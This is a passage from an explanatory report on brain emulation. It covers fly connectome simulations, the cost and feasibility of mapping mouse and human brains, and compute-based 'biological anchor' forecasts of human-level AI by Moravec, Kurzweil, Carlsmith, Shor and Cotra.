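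But one of the hand-written rules made the fly turn towards the odour. The body's own program moved the legs, and the rule multiplied the movement of the legs on the side with more odour by

$$1 - 0.8\,|e|\,v$$

Here $e$ is the difference in odour between left and right, and $v$ is the valence, a single number calculated from the mushroom body's output. Suppose the odour difference is 0.5. With the real wiring, the valence was about 1.41, so the legs on the side with the stronger smell moved at 44% of their usual strength and the fly turned towards the smell. With shuffled wiring, the valence was about 0.11, so those legs moved at 96% and the fly barely turned.

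Muñoz Arias rebuilt this experiment to find out how much the wiring had contributed. The fly in his version reached only 22.8 sources, too few to meet his standard for a faithful copy, but the results showed the same pattern when he shuffled the wiring. When he switched off the odour rule, the fly reached 1.9 sources, the same as a random walk. When he kept the rule and fixed the valence at 1, the fly reached 23.5 sources with the real wiring, 22.9 with shuffled wiring and 24.8 without a working mushroom body. The wiring had supplied only the valence, and any network that supplied a similar value would have done as well.

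Minnick and colleagues had seen much the same. In a separate test with three sources, fixing the valence allowed flies with no mushroom body to reach all three. The researchers write that this doesn't show that the connectome calculates the turn. So the two papers agree about what happened. The abstract by Minnick and colleagues says that navigation "needs the measured wiring", but it needs the wiring only to set the valence.

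In a living fly, punishment weakens synapses from Kenyon cells that were active at the time. Minnick and colleagues added this learning rule to the model. All 20 simulated flies approached the odour before training, but none did afterwards, because its valence had become negative and the turning rule steered them away. In the original model, however, punishment without any odour had almost the same effect, because most Kenyon cells were active all the time. The simulated fly learned to connect the odour with punishment only in the version with the weakened loop.

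### What the wiring did by itself

Muñoz Arias also ran BANC and the male map in two simulated bodies built by other researchers, NeuroMechFly for walking and flybody for flight. He labelled every part he had to add and calls these parts stand-ins.

| Behaviour | Did the wiring produce it? | What he added |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the proboscis to sugar | Yes, in both flies | Nothing |
| Resisting a push on a leg joint | Yes, though more weakly in BANC | Nothing |
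| Moving a leg rhythmically | Reliably only in a model that uses firing rates instead of spikes | A steady command signal |
| Signalling take-off from an approaching object | Escape neurons responded on the correct side in the male only | A detector that decides when to take off |
| Standing and walking on six legs | No | An existing walking controller |
| Staying upright in the air | No, the fly tipped over within a quarter of a second | A trained flight controller |

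The brain models could direct the stand-ins. For example, activating one descending neuron turned the flying body towards the same side in both flies. But the stand-ins coordinated the movements and kept the body balanced.

He then replaced the simulated muscles with electric motors, springs and other devices, without changing the wiring. The resistance to a push survived in 39 of 40 versions of the body, but walking speed varied from about 5 to 14 millimetres a second depending on how quickly the devices responded. This suggests that the reflex comes from the wiring, while walking speed comes from the controller and the body.

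Muñoz Arias's paper is a single-author preprint, and he reports that an AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, wrote most of the code. He checked his simulator against an established one, and the two matched spike for spike. A more serious weakness is that many of his tests used only five shuffled networks. Even if shuffling made no difference, the real network would have a one-in-three chance of giving the highest or lowest of the six results. He therefore relies mainly on results that hold across several kinds of shuffling and in both flies.

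The two flies often responded differently. Touching the antennae made the male back away when it had no command to walk, but had no such effect on the female. Some of these differences come from gaps in the data, since researchers haven't identified many of the neurons in BANC's left visual system. With only one fly of each sex, nobody can say whether the other differences reflect sex, individual variation or mistakes in the maps.

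The leg rhythm shows that a model can produce part of a behaviour without the rest. Pugliese and colleagues had found a small rhythm-generating circuit in simulations of the nerve cord. *ApproxBrain* confirms that 148 neurons are enough for the rhythm in that simulation. Of these, 145 carry commands in or drive the muscles, and removing any one of the other three stops the circuit from working properly. However, the reduced circuit reportedly can't change its frequency when the command changes, as a fly must do to speed up. These results come from a simulation, and a living fly may need many more neurons.

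Muñoz Arias offers several possible reasons why the simulated fly didn't walk, even though all six legs moved rhythmically. The number of synapses is only a rough guide to the strength of a connection. The models also leave out neuromodulators and most electrical connections, and the simulated body may move differently from a real one when its muscles are relaxed. His experiments can't show which of these explanations are correct.

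### How close the models are to an emulation

The untrained models come fairly close to meeting Zanichelli and colleagues' requirements for a minimal brain emulation, but the trained model by Jin and colleagues doesn't.

| Requirement | Untrained spiking models | Trained model by Jin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all neurons | Yes | Yes, for the brain |
| Accurate connectome | Partly, with many missing synapses and some wrong signs | Partly, with the same kinds of problem |
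| Diverse types of cell | Barely, since neurons differ only in wiring and sign | Has different values for each neuron, but from training |
| Timescale of spikes | Yes, in steps of 0.1 milliseconds | No, its neurons don't spike |
| At least point neurons | Yes | No, its neurons are artificial units |

Whether Shiu's model and its successors qualify as minimal emulations depends on how strictly someone reads "accurate" and "diverse". The label would be defensible, but it wouldn't mean the models are faithful, because Zanichelli and colleagues measure faithfulness separately. A model is not a faithful copy of a fly if most of its Kenyon cells respond to every smell and it can't stand up.

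Eon's fly uses Shiu's brain model, so the same judgement applies to its brain. Its walking is a simulation in the report's sense, because its legs move like a real fly's but for a different reason. Shiu is one of the report's five authors, so he knows this distinction.

A lack of computing power doesn't explain the shortcomings. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, a single graphics processor can simulate an entire insect-sized nervous system. The database of parts and connections that Sandberg and Bostrom called for is now large and fairly good for the fly, but the untrained models use the same local rule for every neuron and mostly leave the connections fixed. To find out which other details matter, Zanichelli and colleagues recommend recording the activity of individual small animals, including flies, and then mapping the wiring and molecules of the same animals before attempting a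 mammal.

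## From a fly to a human: data, cost and time

A mouse brain has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly's, and a human brain has about 1,200 times as many as a mouse's. To copy a brain as Sandberg and Bostrom propose, engineers need a map of its wiring and enough information about how its neurons behave. Whether this is tractable in the ordinary sense depends on how much money and time it would take to get both for a human brain.

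### How researchers map a brain, and where they get stuck

To map a brain with an electron microscope, researchers preserve it, slice it, and photograph the slices. They then trace the neurons with software and proofread the result for neurons that the software has broken into pieces or joined together.

Zimmer (2025) describes in the New York Times how a large American project mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse brain. The team first recorded neuron activity while the mouse watched videos of landscapes, then hardened the tissue, cut it into 28,000 slices and photographed each one. Their software traced 200,000 cells and 523 million connections, but much of the map is still a rough draft. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, by January 2025 people had proofread only about 1,700 axons in a block with about 120,000 neurons.

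Proofreading takes so long because even very accurate software makes many mistakes. An axon one millimetre long passes through 50,000 images if each section is 20 nanometres thick. If the software followed it correctly from one image to the next 99.99% of the time, it would still make about five mistakes. One mistake can cut off a branch and all its synapses.

The slowest step depends on the size of the brain. For the first worm map, it was tracing by hand. For the fly, it was proofreading. Schons puts this at 20 to 30 minutes per neuron, which comes to about 30 years of full-time work for one person for the whole fly brain. Proofreading a mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more.

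Imaging a whole human brain would be a huge task even without proofreading. According to *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024), one team took 326 days to image about a cubic millimetre of human brain. At that pace, imaging a whole brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres would take about a million years. Zanichelli and colleagues report that finishing within a decade would require about 30,000 electron microscopes. They price an advanced one at $0.5 million to $10 million, so the microscopes alone would cost $15 billion to $300 billion.

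### The price of a neuron

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars. Recent work on larval zebrafish, which have roughly 100,000 neurons, has cost about $100 per neuron. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects that the cost will fall towards $1 per neuron by 2030. Schons calculates that a billion-dollar budget would pay for a map of a whole mouse brain at about $10 per neuron, or a human brain at about one cent per neuron.

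| Price per neuron | Source of the price | Mouse brain | Human brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $16,500 | First worm map | $1.2 trillion | $1.4 quadrillion |
| $1,000 | Schons's figure for proofreading a rodent neuron | $70 billion | $86 trillion |
| $100 | Recent larval zebrafish work | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| $10 | Schons's target for a mouse | $700 million | $860 billion |
| $1 | Projection for 2030 | $70 million | $86 billion |
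| $0.01 | Schons's target for a human | $700,000 | $860 million |

The price has fallen by a factor of 165 in about 40 years. It would have to fall by another factor of 10,000 for a map of a human brain to cost a billion dollars. The $100 row also underestimates today's price for mammals, because their neurons are larger and have more branches than a young fish's.

### From billions to millions for a mouse

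In 2023 the British medical charity Wellcome published an estimate for mapping a whole mouse brain. As Schons reports it, imaging would cost $200–300 million and proofreading $7–21 billion, and the project would take up to 17 years. Wellcome's *Scaling connectomics* estimates that proofreading would take about 100,000 person-years. E11 Bio (2024), a nonprofit developing another way to trace neurons, says proofreading makes up more than 95% of the total cost, but the costs it lists for each step give a share between 86% and 95%.

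These estimates are rough. A hundred thousand person-years is about three hours per neuron, but at 40 hours per neuron, proofreading would take 1.4 million person-years. The estimates probably differ partly because the 40-hour figure comes from pyramidal cells, which are among the hardest to trace, while most of a mouse's neurons are much smaller cells in the cerebellum.

Automated tracing has since improved. In 2025 Google Research released PATHFINDER, a program that generates many ways of joining neuron fragments, then uses a second model to check whether each result is shaped like a real neuron. Its developers reported that it let people proofread 84 times as much tissue in the same time. If it worked that well on a whole mouse brain, Wellcome's proofreading estimate of $7–21 billion would fall to $83–250 million, about the same as the cost of imaging. However, Zanichelli and colleagues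 point out that the result comes from a preprint and from high-quality images made with one method. A whole brain would have more torn and missing slices.

Expansion microscopy could make the imaging cheaper too. Researchers soak brain tissue in a gel that swells in water, which enlarges the tissue evenly. An ordinary light microscope can't separate details closer together than about 250 nanometres. If the tissue swells to 16 times its width, details that were about 16 nanometres apart end up about 250 nanometres apart, far enough for the microscope to separate them. Zanichelli and colleagues report that one team resolved details of about 20 nanometres across the image and 50 in depth, enough to trace neurons in mouse cortex.

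Researchers can also stain the swollen tissue to show particular proteins. The stains reveal synapse types and some electrical connections, which electron microscope maps usually miss. Missing this information caused several failures in the fly models. E11 Bio also uses stains to help trace neurons. Viruses deliver a random selection from 18 marker proteins to each neuron, so neighbouring neurons usually have different "barcodes" and software can match two pieces of the same neuron across a gap.

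Schons wrote in 2026 that, with these advances, researchers could map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, though later in the essay he put the cost of the first map in the "low hundreds of millions". Marblestone and Payne propose such a project in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment* and think it could soon cost closer to $30 million.

A large fall in cost since 2023 is plausible, but these are forecasts, and the methods have worked only on tiny samples. The barcode demonstration covered about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre, and a mouse brain is 50,000 times larger. Viruses injected into the bloodstream reach at most about 20% of brain cells, so most neurons would have no barcode. Mapping a human brain with barcodes would also mean giving the viruses to a living person, which would be much harder to justify than scanning a donated brain.

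Mapping a human brain would be extremely expensive even with cheap microscopes. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* calculates that $100 million would buy 400 microscopes at $250,000 each, which could image a mouse brain in 3.75 years and a human brain in about 9,000. Imaging the human brain in ten years would require about $90 billion worth of microscopes. Schons gets a similar figure, about $100 billion for the first human map, by multiplying the cost of a mouse map by 1,000.

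### Storing the images

A brain image consists of voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels. If each voxel is a cube 10 nanometres wide, a cubic millimetre contains 10¹⁵ of them. At two bytes per voxel, a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres needs

$$500 \times 10^{15} \times 2 = 10^{18} \text{ bytes}$$

This is one exabyte, or a million terabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images of a human brain would need 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (2,000 to 2,800 exabytes). They cite an estimate of 16 zettabytes for all the world's digital storage in 2025, so the images would fill at least an eighth of it.

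But software has already compressed brain images by a factor of 128 without making neurons harder to trace. At that ratio, the images of a human brain would take up about 16 to 22 exabytes, which a few very large data centres could hold. Storage would be a major expense but a less serious obstacle than imaging.

### Recording a living brain

A preserved brain doesn't change, so researchers can take years to scan it and divide the slices among many microscopes. But to see how neurons affect one another, researchers have to record the neurons' activity simultaneously in a living animal, and fast enough to detect spikes that last about a thousandth of a second.

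According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has recorded over 90% of any species' neurons at once in enough detail to distinguish single neurons and single spikes. Researchers have come closest with larval zebrafish, at about 80% of the brain, and the worm, at about half of its neurons. These recordings typically capture 1 to 30 images a second, too slow to show every spike. Schons adds that when the worm is free to crawl, the share of its neurons recorded falls below a third, because its head swings and its body bends into shapes that tracking software can't follow. In mice, the record is about a million neurons, or 1.4% of the brain.

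Larger brains are harder to record because most of their neurons are deep inside. Electrodes can detect every spike from nearby neurons, but each probe damages the tissue it passes through, and covering a whole brain would take far too many probes. Researchers can also engineer neurons to glow when they are active, but brain tissue scatters light. The best microscopes for this method can image about 1.3 millimetres deep, while the centre of a human brain is several centimetres from the surface. Stronger light heats and damages the cells.

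Zanichelli and colleagues think that recording every neuron in a human brain will remain impossible. A new method might change that, but none of the methods they review is close to doing it. Researchers will therefore probably map all the wiring of large brains long before they record every neuron in them, if they ever do. But wiring alone was not enough to predict the activity of the worm's 300 neurons.

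### Learning the rules in small animals

The plan by Zanichelli and colleagues to record the brains of small animals and then map those same brains could help make up for the lack of recordings from larger animals. Researchers would also stimulate chosen neurons to see how others respond. With data from many animals, they could train a program to predict a neuron's behavior from its shape, connections and proteins. If the program worked on animals outside its training data, they could apply it to a preserved mouse brain, and eventually to a human one.

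Schons describes a project by Harvard, Google Research and the Janelia research campus that recorded the activity of 70,000 neurons in one larval zebrafish and then scanned the same brain. The project has cost over $10 million since 2019, and proofreading was still under way when he wrote.

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's result is encouraging for this plan because it suggests that a wiring map can make up for many missing recordings. But a rule learned from fish might not hold for people. Human neurons have more branches and thousands more synapses, and the human cortex contains cell types that fish lack. The cubic millimetre of mouse cortex could provide an early test because researchers have mapped its wiring and recorded its activity.

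The maps might also leave out molecules that matter. Researchers have made more than 20 proteins visible in one piece of expanded tissue. Studies of the mouse brain have found between 500 and 850 peptides, the family of small molecules that includes neuropeptides. Schons warns that an accurate model of a neuron might need hundreds of molecular labels.

Learning may be the hardest part to infer. Because scanning destroys the brain, researchers can't map it again a week later to see which synapses have changed. A model could therefore predict the next few seconds of activity correctly but fail to form memories. A human emulation with that flaw wouldn't be human-level AI, because it couldn't learn a new job as a typical person can.

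### Timetables, and a forecast that failed

Schons thinks researchers could produce an accurate emulation of a fly or larval zebrafish in three to eight years, given about $100 million. If that succeeds, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these dates optimistic and says the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer, which could delay a human emulation until the 2090s. His budget for the human emulation is lower than the $100 billion he gives for mapping a human brain alone, but the $100 billion assumes today's equipment prices.

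An Allen Institute article also gives three to eight years for a fly or zebrafish and "a few decades" for a human, but it is about the same survey, so it isn't independent support.

Eon Systems, the company behind the simulated fly, aims to emulate a mouse within two years. Nobody has a complete wiring map of a mouse brain. An American programme launched in 2023 aims to scan about a thirtieth of one by 2028, and even Schons's optimistic plan for the whole brain takes five years. Unless Eon can map a brain much faster than anyone has, it would have to guess most of the wiring. The result might be a useful simulation, but it wouldn't meet Zanichelli and colleagues' minimum for an emulation, which requires an accurate connectome.

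The Human Brain Project is a reason to be careful with all these dates. The neuroscientist Henry Markram started the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland in 2005 to build a digital rodent brain, and in a 2009 talk he said that building a human brain was possible within ten years. In 2013 the European Union launched the Human Brain Project under his leadership and planned to spend about €1 billion on it over a decade. The following year, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its aims and management. Markram lost control of the project, which turned towards brain atlases and shared software. It ended in 2023, after spending about €600 million, without a working simulation of a human brain.

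Blue Brain didn't produce a whole rodent brain either. Zanichelli and colleagues describe its most important recent model, which covers 36 cubic millimetres of rat cortex and has 4.2 million neurons, about 2% of the neurons in a rat's brain. Blue Brain had no wiring map, so its software placed realistically shaped neurons in a virtual block of tissue, connected those whose branches came close together, and removed connections until the number of synapses was plausible. Critics objected that the wiring was realistic only statistically.

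Computing power wasn't the main problem. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China reported a simulation with 86 billion simple neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors. It ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain. They estimated the model's wiring from brain scans far too coarse to show individual cells. The model reproduced some of the patterns in those scans but couldn't hold a conversation.

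Today's forecasters have learned part of the lesson, since they want to collect the data first and test their methods on small animals. They also have fly maps, which Markram didn't have in 2009. But their dates for mice and humans depend on funding they haven't been promised and methods that nobody has used on a whole brain.

### Emulation or another kind of AI first?

Human-level AI will probably arrive by another route before anyone emulates a human brain. Researchers first have to emulate a fish or fly faithfully, then a mouse, then a human. Each stage is slow, and even on Schons's optimistic dates the last one isn't reached until the late 2040s. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Far more people and money go into other kinds of AI, which improved substantially within months in 2026.

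Emulation could produce human-level AI first only if the other approaches fail to produce it for at least another twenty years. That might happen if the systems they produce can't acquire practical skills or keep learning from daily life. A faithful emulation would already have the brain's way of doing both, though it would still need a body. If Brooks is right that the usual approaches will take centuries to reach human-level AI, emulation could come first even if it took until the 2090s.

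AI tools could speed up emulation, as they have already sped up tracing. But Schons doubts that they would speed up every step equally, because chemicals take time to soak into tissue and microscopes take time to scan it. In the plan Wellcome published for mapping a mouse brain, imaging takes about five of the 17 years. Even if AI did everything else instantly, the project would still take about five years, a speedup of only about 3.4 times. More microscopes could shorten the imaging, but someone would have to build and pay for them.

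AI might help more by working out how neurons behave from limited data, or by designing better experiments. But an AI that could run most of a neuroscience programme by itself would already have many of the abilities human-level AI needs. The more brain emulation depends on AI like that, the less likely it is to arrive before human-level AI built by other means.

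## Comparing brains and machines by computing power and energy

Forecasters use the brain to estimate how much computing power human-level AI will need, even when they have no plans to copy a brain. They call a biological quantity used this way a biological anchor. For example, if a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, a computer that fast might be enough, given the right program. The same reasoning gives figures for insects, so it can also test the claim that computers are too weak to match a bee.

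### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understood it unusually well and robot vision programs did a similar job. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, measured computing power in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. He reasoned as follows:

1. The retina checks about a million patches of an image for edges or movement, ten times a second.
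2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement.
3. Matching the retina therefore takes 10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes 10¹⁴ instructions a second, or 100 million MIPS.

Extrapolating from the retina to the whole brain is the weakest step, because it assumes that every piece of brain computes as much as a piece of retina the same size. Moravec estimated that the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain has 100 billion. Scaling by neurons instead of volume would have given him 10¹², a hundred times lower. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he recalls that he scaled by neurons in the 1980s and got 10¹³. He later called the method a "risky extrapolation".

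Moravec tried to check his answer against chess. Deep Blue, the computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, did work equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for a brain. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and Moravec could have defended a tenth or a thousandth just as easily.

Moravec's figure works out to only 1,000 instructions a second per neuron, which he says is probably too few to simulate a real neuron. He was estimating what an efficient program would need to do the same job as a group of about a thousand neurons, so his figure doesn't show how much computing power emulating a brain would take.

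### Did the insects arrive on time?

Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, wrote that personal computers had matched insect nervous systems in 1999. By his conversion, a self-driving van with a 100-MIPS computer had the mental power of a housefly. He expected robots to progress from the level of insects to that of lizards, mice, monkeys and finally people as computers improved.

Kurzweil counted connections instead. Kurzweil, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per connection per second, which makes 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second for a human brain. He then fitted a curve to the calculations per second that $1,000 had bought during the twentieth century:

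$$10^{\,6 \times 3.4^{(\text{year}-1900)/100} \,-\, 11}$$

Kurzweil's curve rises faster than an ordinary exponential because he thought the growth rate was itself growing. It gives about 2.5 × 10⁹ for 2000 and 10¹⁶ for 2023. Washington Monthly reported in a 2005 post on his next book that he thought a $1,000 computer already had enough power to emulate an insect's brain.

| Forecast | What happened |
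|---|---|
| Moravec: personal computers matched insects in 1999 | Plausible for very efficient programs, but not for simulating an insect's neurons |
| Moravec: lizard-level robots for almost any simple chore, perhaps by 2010 | They didn't arrive |
| Moravec: cheap computers powerful enough for humanlike robots in the 2020s | About right, by his own figure for the brain |
| Kurzweil: a supercomputer matches a human brain by 2010 | China's Tianhe-2 passed his figure in 2013 |
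| Kurzweil: a $1,000 computer matches a human brain around 2023 | Still at least ten times too slow in 2025 |

The first row depends on what "matched" means. The spiking models of the fly update about 140,000 neurons 10,000 times a second. Even at ten operations per update, that is 1.4 × 10¹⁰ operations a second, over ten times what a good personal computer could do in 1999.

The two forecasts for cheap human-level hardware had different outcomes mainly because Kurzweil's target was 200 times higher than Moravec's. Nvidia's RTX 5080 graphics card, which went on sale in January 2025 for $999, performs about 5.6 × 10¹³ FLOP/s in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, roughly half of Moravec's figure. Kurzweil's curve is based on simpler calculations, so it is fairer to compare his target with Nvidia's highest figure for the card, 1.8 × 10¹⁵ very low-precision operations a second. That is about a tenth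 of what he forecast for 2023. He missed by more if judged against the earlier date of around 2020, which he gave elsewhere in the same essay and repeated in *Scientific American*'s *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008).

Moravec's largest error was to expect broadly useful robots once hardware reached the level of a lizard's brain. Such robots did not follow. He did correctly foresee small robot vacuum cleaners in 2000, two years before the Roomba went on sale. He acknowledged that year that a moved bar code or a blocked corridor easily confused "insectlike" robots. He expected more computing power to solve much of this, because he thought computing power set the pace of progress in AI. In an exchange published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked whether that meant it would make sense to give a few researchers supercomputers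 and fire all the others.

In *Singularity missed*, Piekniewski (2024) argues that Kurzweil's chart is already at least 23 years late, because nobody has built a machine with the insect brain capability it projected for $1,000. This criticism is fair when aimed at people who read the chart as a forecast of what machines will do. But Kurzweil wrote that enough hardware is "necessary but not sufficient" and that the software matters more. He expected people to have largely mastered the software by 2029. Piekniewski also asks whether brains belong on a chart of computers at all, which is harder to answer.

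### Carlsmith's estimate for the human brain

The most careful attempt to answer this question is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) by Joseph Carlsmith, who worked for Open Philanthropy, a funder that wanted to know when advanced AI might arrive. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. The one he relied on most adds up the computation needed to model the brain's signals. This includes calculating how each spike that reaches a synapse affects the next neuron, and working out when each neuron fires.

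| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes reaching each synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOP for each arriving spike | 1 | 100 |
| **FLOP/s for all synapses** | **10¹³** | **10¹⁷** |
| Neurons | 10¹¹ | 10¹¹ |
| FLOP/s to decide when one neuron fires | 10² | 10⁶ |
| **FLOP/s for all firing decisions** | **10¹³** | **10¹⁷** |

The low spike rates explain most of the gap between this range and LeCun's 10¹⁸. LeCun assumed up to 1,000 signals a second at every connection, but most neurons are silent most of the time.

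Carlsmith used the other methods mainly as checks. One compares part of the brain with a program that does a similar job, as Moravec did with the retina. Carlsmith gave this less weight because nobody knows exactly what the visual cortex does, and the retina may not be typical of the brain. Some recent models of retinal neurons also suggest higher estimates than Moravec's. He only briefly considered another method, based on how much information neurons send one another.

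The remaining method sets an upper limit from physics. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, which depends on the temperature. A brain that runs on 20 watts at 310 kelvin, or body temperature, can therefore erase at most

$$\frac{20}{1.38 \times 10^{-23} \times 310 \times \ln 2} \approx 7 \times 10^{21} \text{ bits per second}$$

If each FLOP involves erasing at least one bit, the brain can do the equivalent of at most about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Carlsmith didn't consider this argument conclusive, but he put the chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹ FLOP/s to match the brain below 10%. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough.

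Carlsmith estimates how much computing power is enough to match the brain, but a program that works differently from a brain could need far less. A person takes a few seconds to add two six-digit numbers, which amounts to a few quadrillion FLOP at Carlsmith's best guess, while a computer needs one FLOP. A program that works differently could also need more of another resource, such as memory. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich once simulated a brain-sized network that had too many synapses to store. Their strengths alone would have filled 10,000 terabytes, so his program had to regenerate the wiring at every time step.

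Carlsmith warned that the experts he talked to may have been more sympathetic than most to low estimates. Some of them assumed that a simple model of a neuron was good enough until someone showed otherwise, while others assumed that all the chemistry mattered until someone showed that it didn't. The poor results of the simple neurons in the worm and fly models somewhat support the second group's view, although many of those failures came from missing data, which more FLOP/s wouldn't fix.

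### What a bee's choice costs

Eleni Shor, an Open Philanthropy intern who posted as guicost, tested this kind of estimate in 2021 by comparing bees with an image classifier. She used a 2004 experiment by Shaowu Zhang, Srinivasan and colleagues. A bee entered a maze and passed a sample picture, then saw four more pictures on a far wall. It got sugar water if it landed on the one that matched the sample. After about 80 rewarded visits each, the bees chose correctly about 60% of the time.

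The researchers then replaced the four pictures with new ones. One belonged to the same category as the sample (star-shaped flowers, round flowers, plant stems or landscapes), but none was identical to it. The bees had only practised matching identical pictures, yet they chose correctly about 60% of the time, against 25% by chance. Shor suspects their mistakes had more to do with eyesight than with learning. She estimates that each picture looked to the bees like a 20-by-20-pixel image, and they did no better when the match was exact.

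For the machine, Shor used a 2019 neural network by Kwonjoon Lee and colleagues, which is shown one small picture from each of five categories and then has to sort a new picture into one of them. Choosing among five options is harder than choosing among the bees' four, so she estimated that the bees would have scored about 55% on a five-way task. A simpler model, in which the bee either recognises the answer or guesses, gives 57%. The network scored 72.8%, the lowest on the list she consulted, where others reached about 90%. But the two tests used different pictures, and she thought the bees' were probably harder to tell apart.

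Shor then applied the middle of Carlsmith's ranges to a bee with a billion synapses and a million neurons:

$$(10^{9} \times 0.3 \times 10) + (10^{6} \times 10^{4}) = 1.3 \times 10^{10} \text{ FLOP/s}$$

| Method | Human brain (operations per second) | Honeybee brain (operations per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1,000 instructions per neuron | 10¹⁴ | 10⁹ |
| Carlsmith's ranges | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁸ to 10¹² |
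| Kurzweil, 200 calculations per connection | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 2 × 10¹¹ |
| LeCun's 2012 assumptions | 10¹⁸ | 10¹³ |

A single modern AI chip performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a hundred times the highest estimate for the bee's brain. By any of these methods, today's computers are fast enough to match an insect's brain in computing power, so whatever they still lack must be something other than speed.

Shor estimated that the bee used about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP to make one choice, assuming that it used only its mushroom bodies, about a third of its brain, and took five seconds to decide. She estimated that Lee's network needs about 2 × 10⁷ FLOP to classify a picture, so the bee seemed to use 1,000 times as much computation to get a slightly worse result.

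That factor of 1,000 changes a great deal with the assumptions behind it.

| Assumption changed | Bee's computation divided by the machine's |
|---|---|
| None | 1,000 |
| The lowest of Carlsmith's figures for synapses and neurons | 17 |
| The highest of those figures | 90,000 |
| The bee uses its whole brain | 3,300 |
| The bee decides in one second | 200 |
| Only a tenth of the mushroom bodies work on the choice | 100 |
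| The machine has to process the sample and all four choices, as the bee does | 200 |
| A direct count of the network's operations | 20 |

The last row corrects what looks like a large underestimate. Shor didn't know how to count the operations in Lee's network directly, so she scaled down a figure for a different network, ResNet-18. But ResNet-18 shrinks a picture before most of its computation, while Lee's network has wider layers and keeps the picture at full size for longer. The four blocks in Lee's network have 64, 160, 320 and 640 filters, and their multiplications and additions total about 10⁹ FLOP for a 32 by 32 pixel picture, 50 times Shor's estimate.

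If the machine also has to process five pictures, its advantage falls to a factor of four. If we also use Carlsmith's lowest figures, the bee uses about 15 times less computation than the machine. The comparison therefore can't show which is more efficient.

Shor was cautious about her result. She pointed out that bees didn't evolve for this task and nobody trained them to classify pictures, whereas Lee's network only classified pictures. Bees also seemed to need far fewer examples. She wasn't sure that bee neurons take as much computing power to model as human ones. The AI researcher Rohin Shah added that a bee also uses its eyes to judge distance and movement, that it could probably cope with a wider range of images than the network, and that it might sometimes land on the wrong picture because it wanted to do something else. He roughly guessed that these biases accounted for a factor of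 50, which would reduce the 1,000 to 20.

### From a bee to a date

Shor and Shah cared about this number because it affects Cotra's forecast of when someone will build "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In her 2020 draft report, Cotra estimated how many FLOP/s such a system would need to run, with a central figure of 10¹⁶, and how much computation it would take to train. She then used trends in chip prices, spending and algorithms to estimate when someone could afford the training.

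Cotra used several anchors for training, including the computation of all of evolution. Another was the computation a brain does while a person grows up. At Carlsmith's best guess, a brain running for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, does

$$10^{15} \times 10^{9} = 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, released in 2023. By Carlsmith's guess, that is 20 human lifetimes of brain computation, yet GPT-4 was not human-level AI. Either the guess is too low, or today's training methods get much less out of each operation than a child's brain does, perhaps because evolution has already shaped the child's brain. Cotra gave the lifetime anchor little weight and relied more on estimates of how much training a neural network needs as it gets larger.

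Shor's result suggested that a machine might need 1,000 times less computation than a brain for the same task. Changing only this in Cotra's model moved the median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2035. Shor advised people to move their estimate only to 2045, and Shah reached about the same date using his factor of 20.

A 1,000-fold change produces a shift of only 15 years because the model assumes exponential growth. A factor of 1,000 is about ten doublings, or one every year and a half over those 15 years. At that rate, the factor of 10,000 across Carlsmith's range corresponds to about 20 years.

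In August 2022 Cotra wrote that she had moved her median forecast earlier, to 2040. She had come to think that AI could transform the world by automating research, even if it couldn't do everything else, and that training such a system might take less computation than she had assumed. These reasons have little to do with the brain's FLOP/s.

### Yudkowsky's objection

In December 2021 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky criticised the whole approach. He imagined Moravec predicting in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive around 2010, and adding that even two tenfold errors would shift the date by only about seven years. Yudkowsky thought Cotra's report repeated Moravec's mistake with more detailed numbers.

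He mainly argued that brains and machines use computation too differently for people to predict how much one needs from how much the other uses. He used energy as an analogy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that human-level AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He also argued that the amount of computation needed depends on which algorithms people know, so a new idea can change it suddenly. A reader of Shor's post had raised a related worry, that Cotra's method assumes people will have found the right algorithm by the time the hardware is ready.

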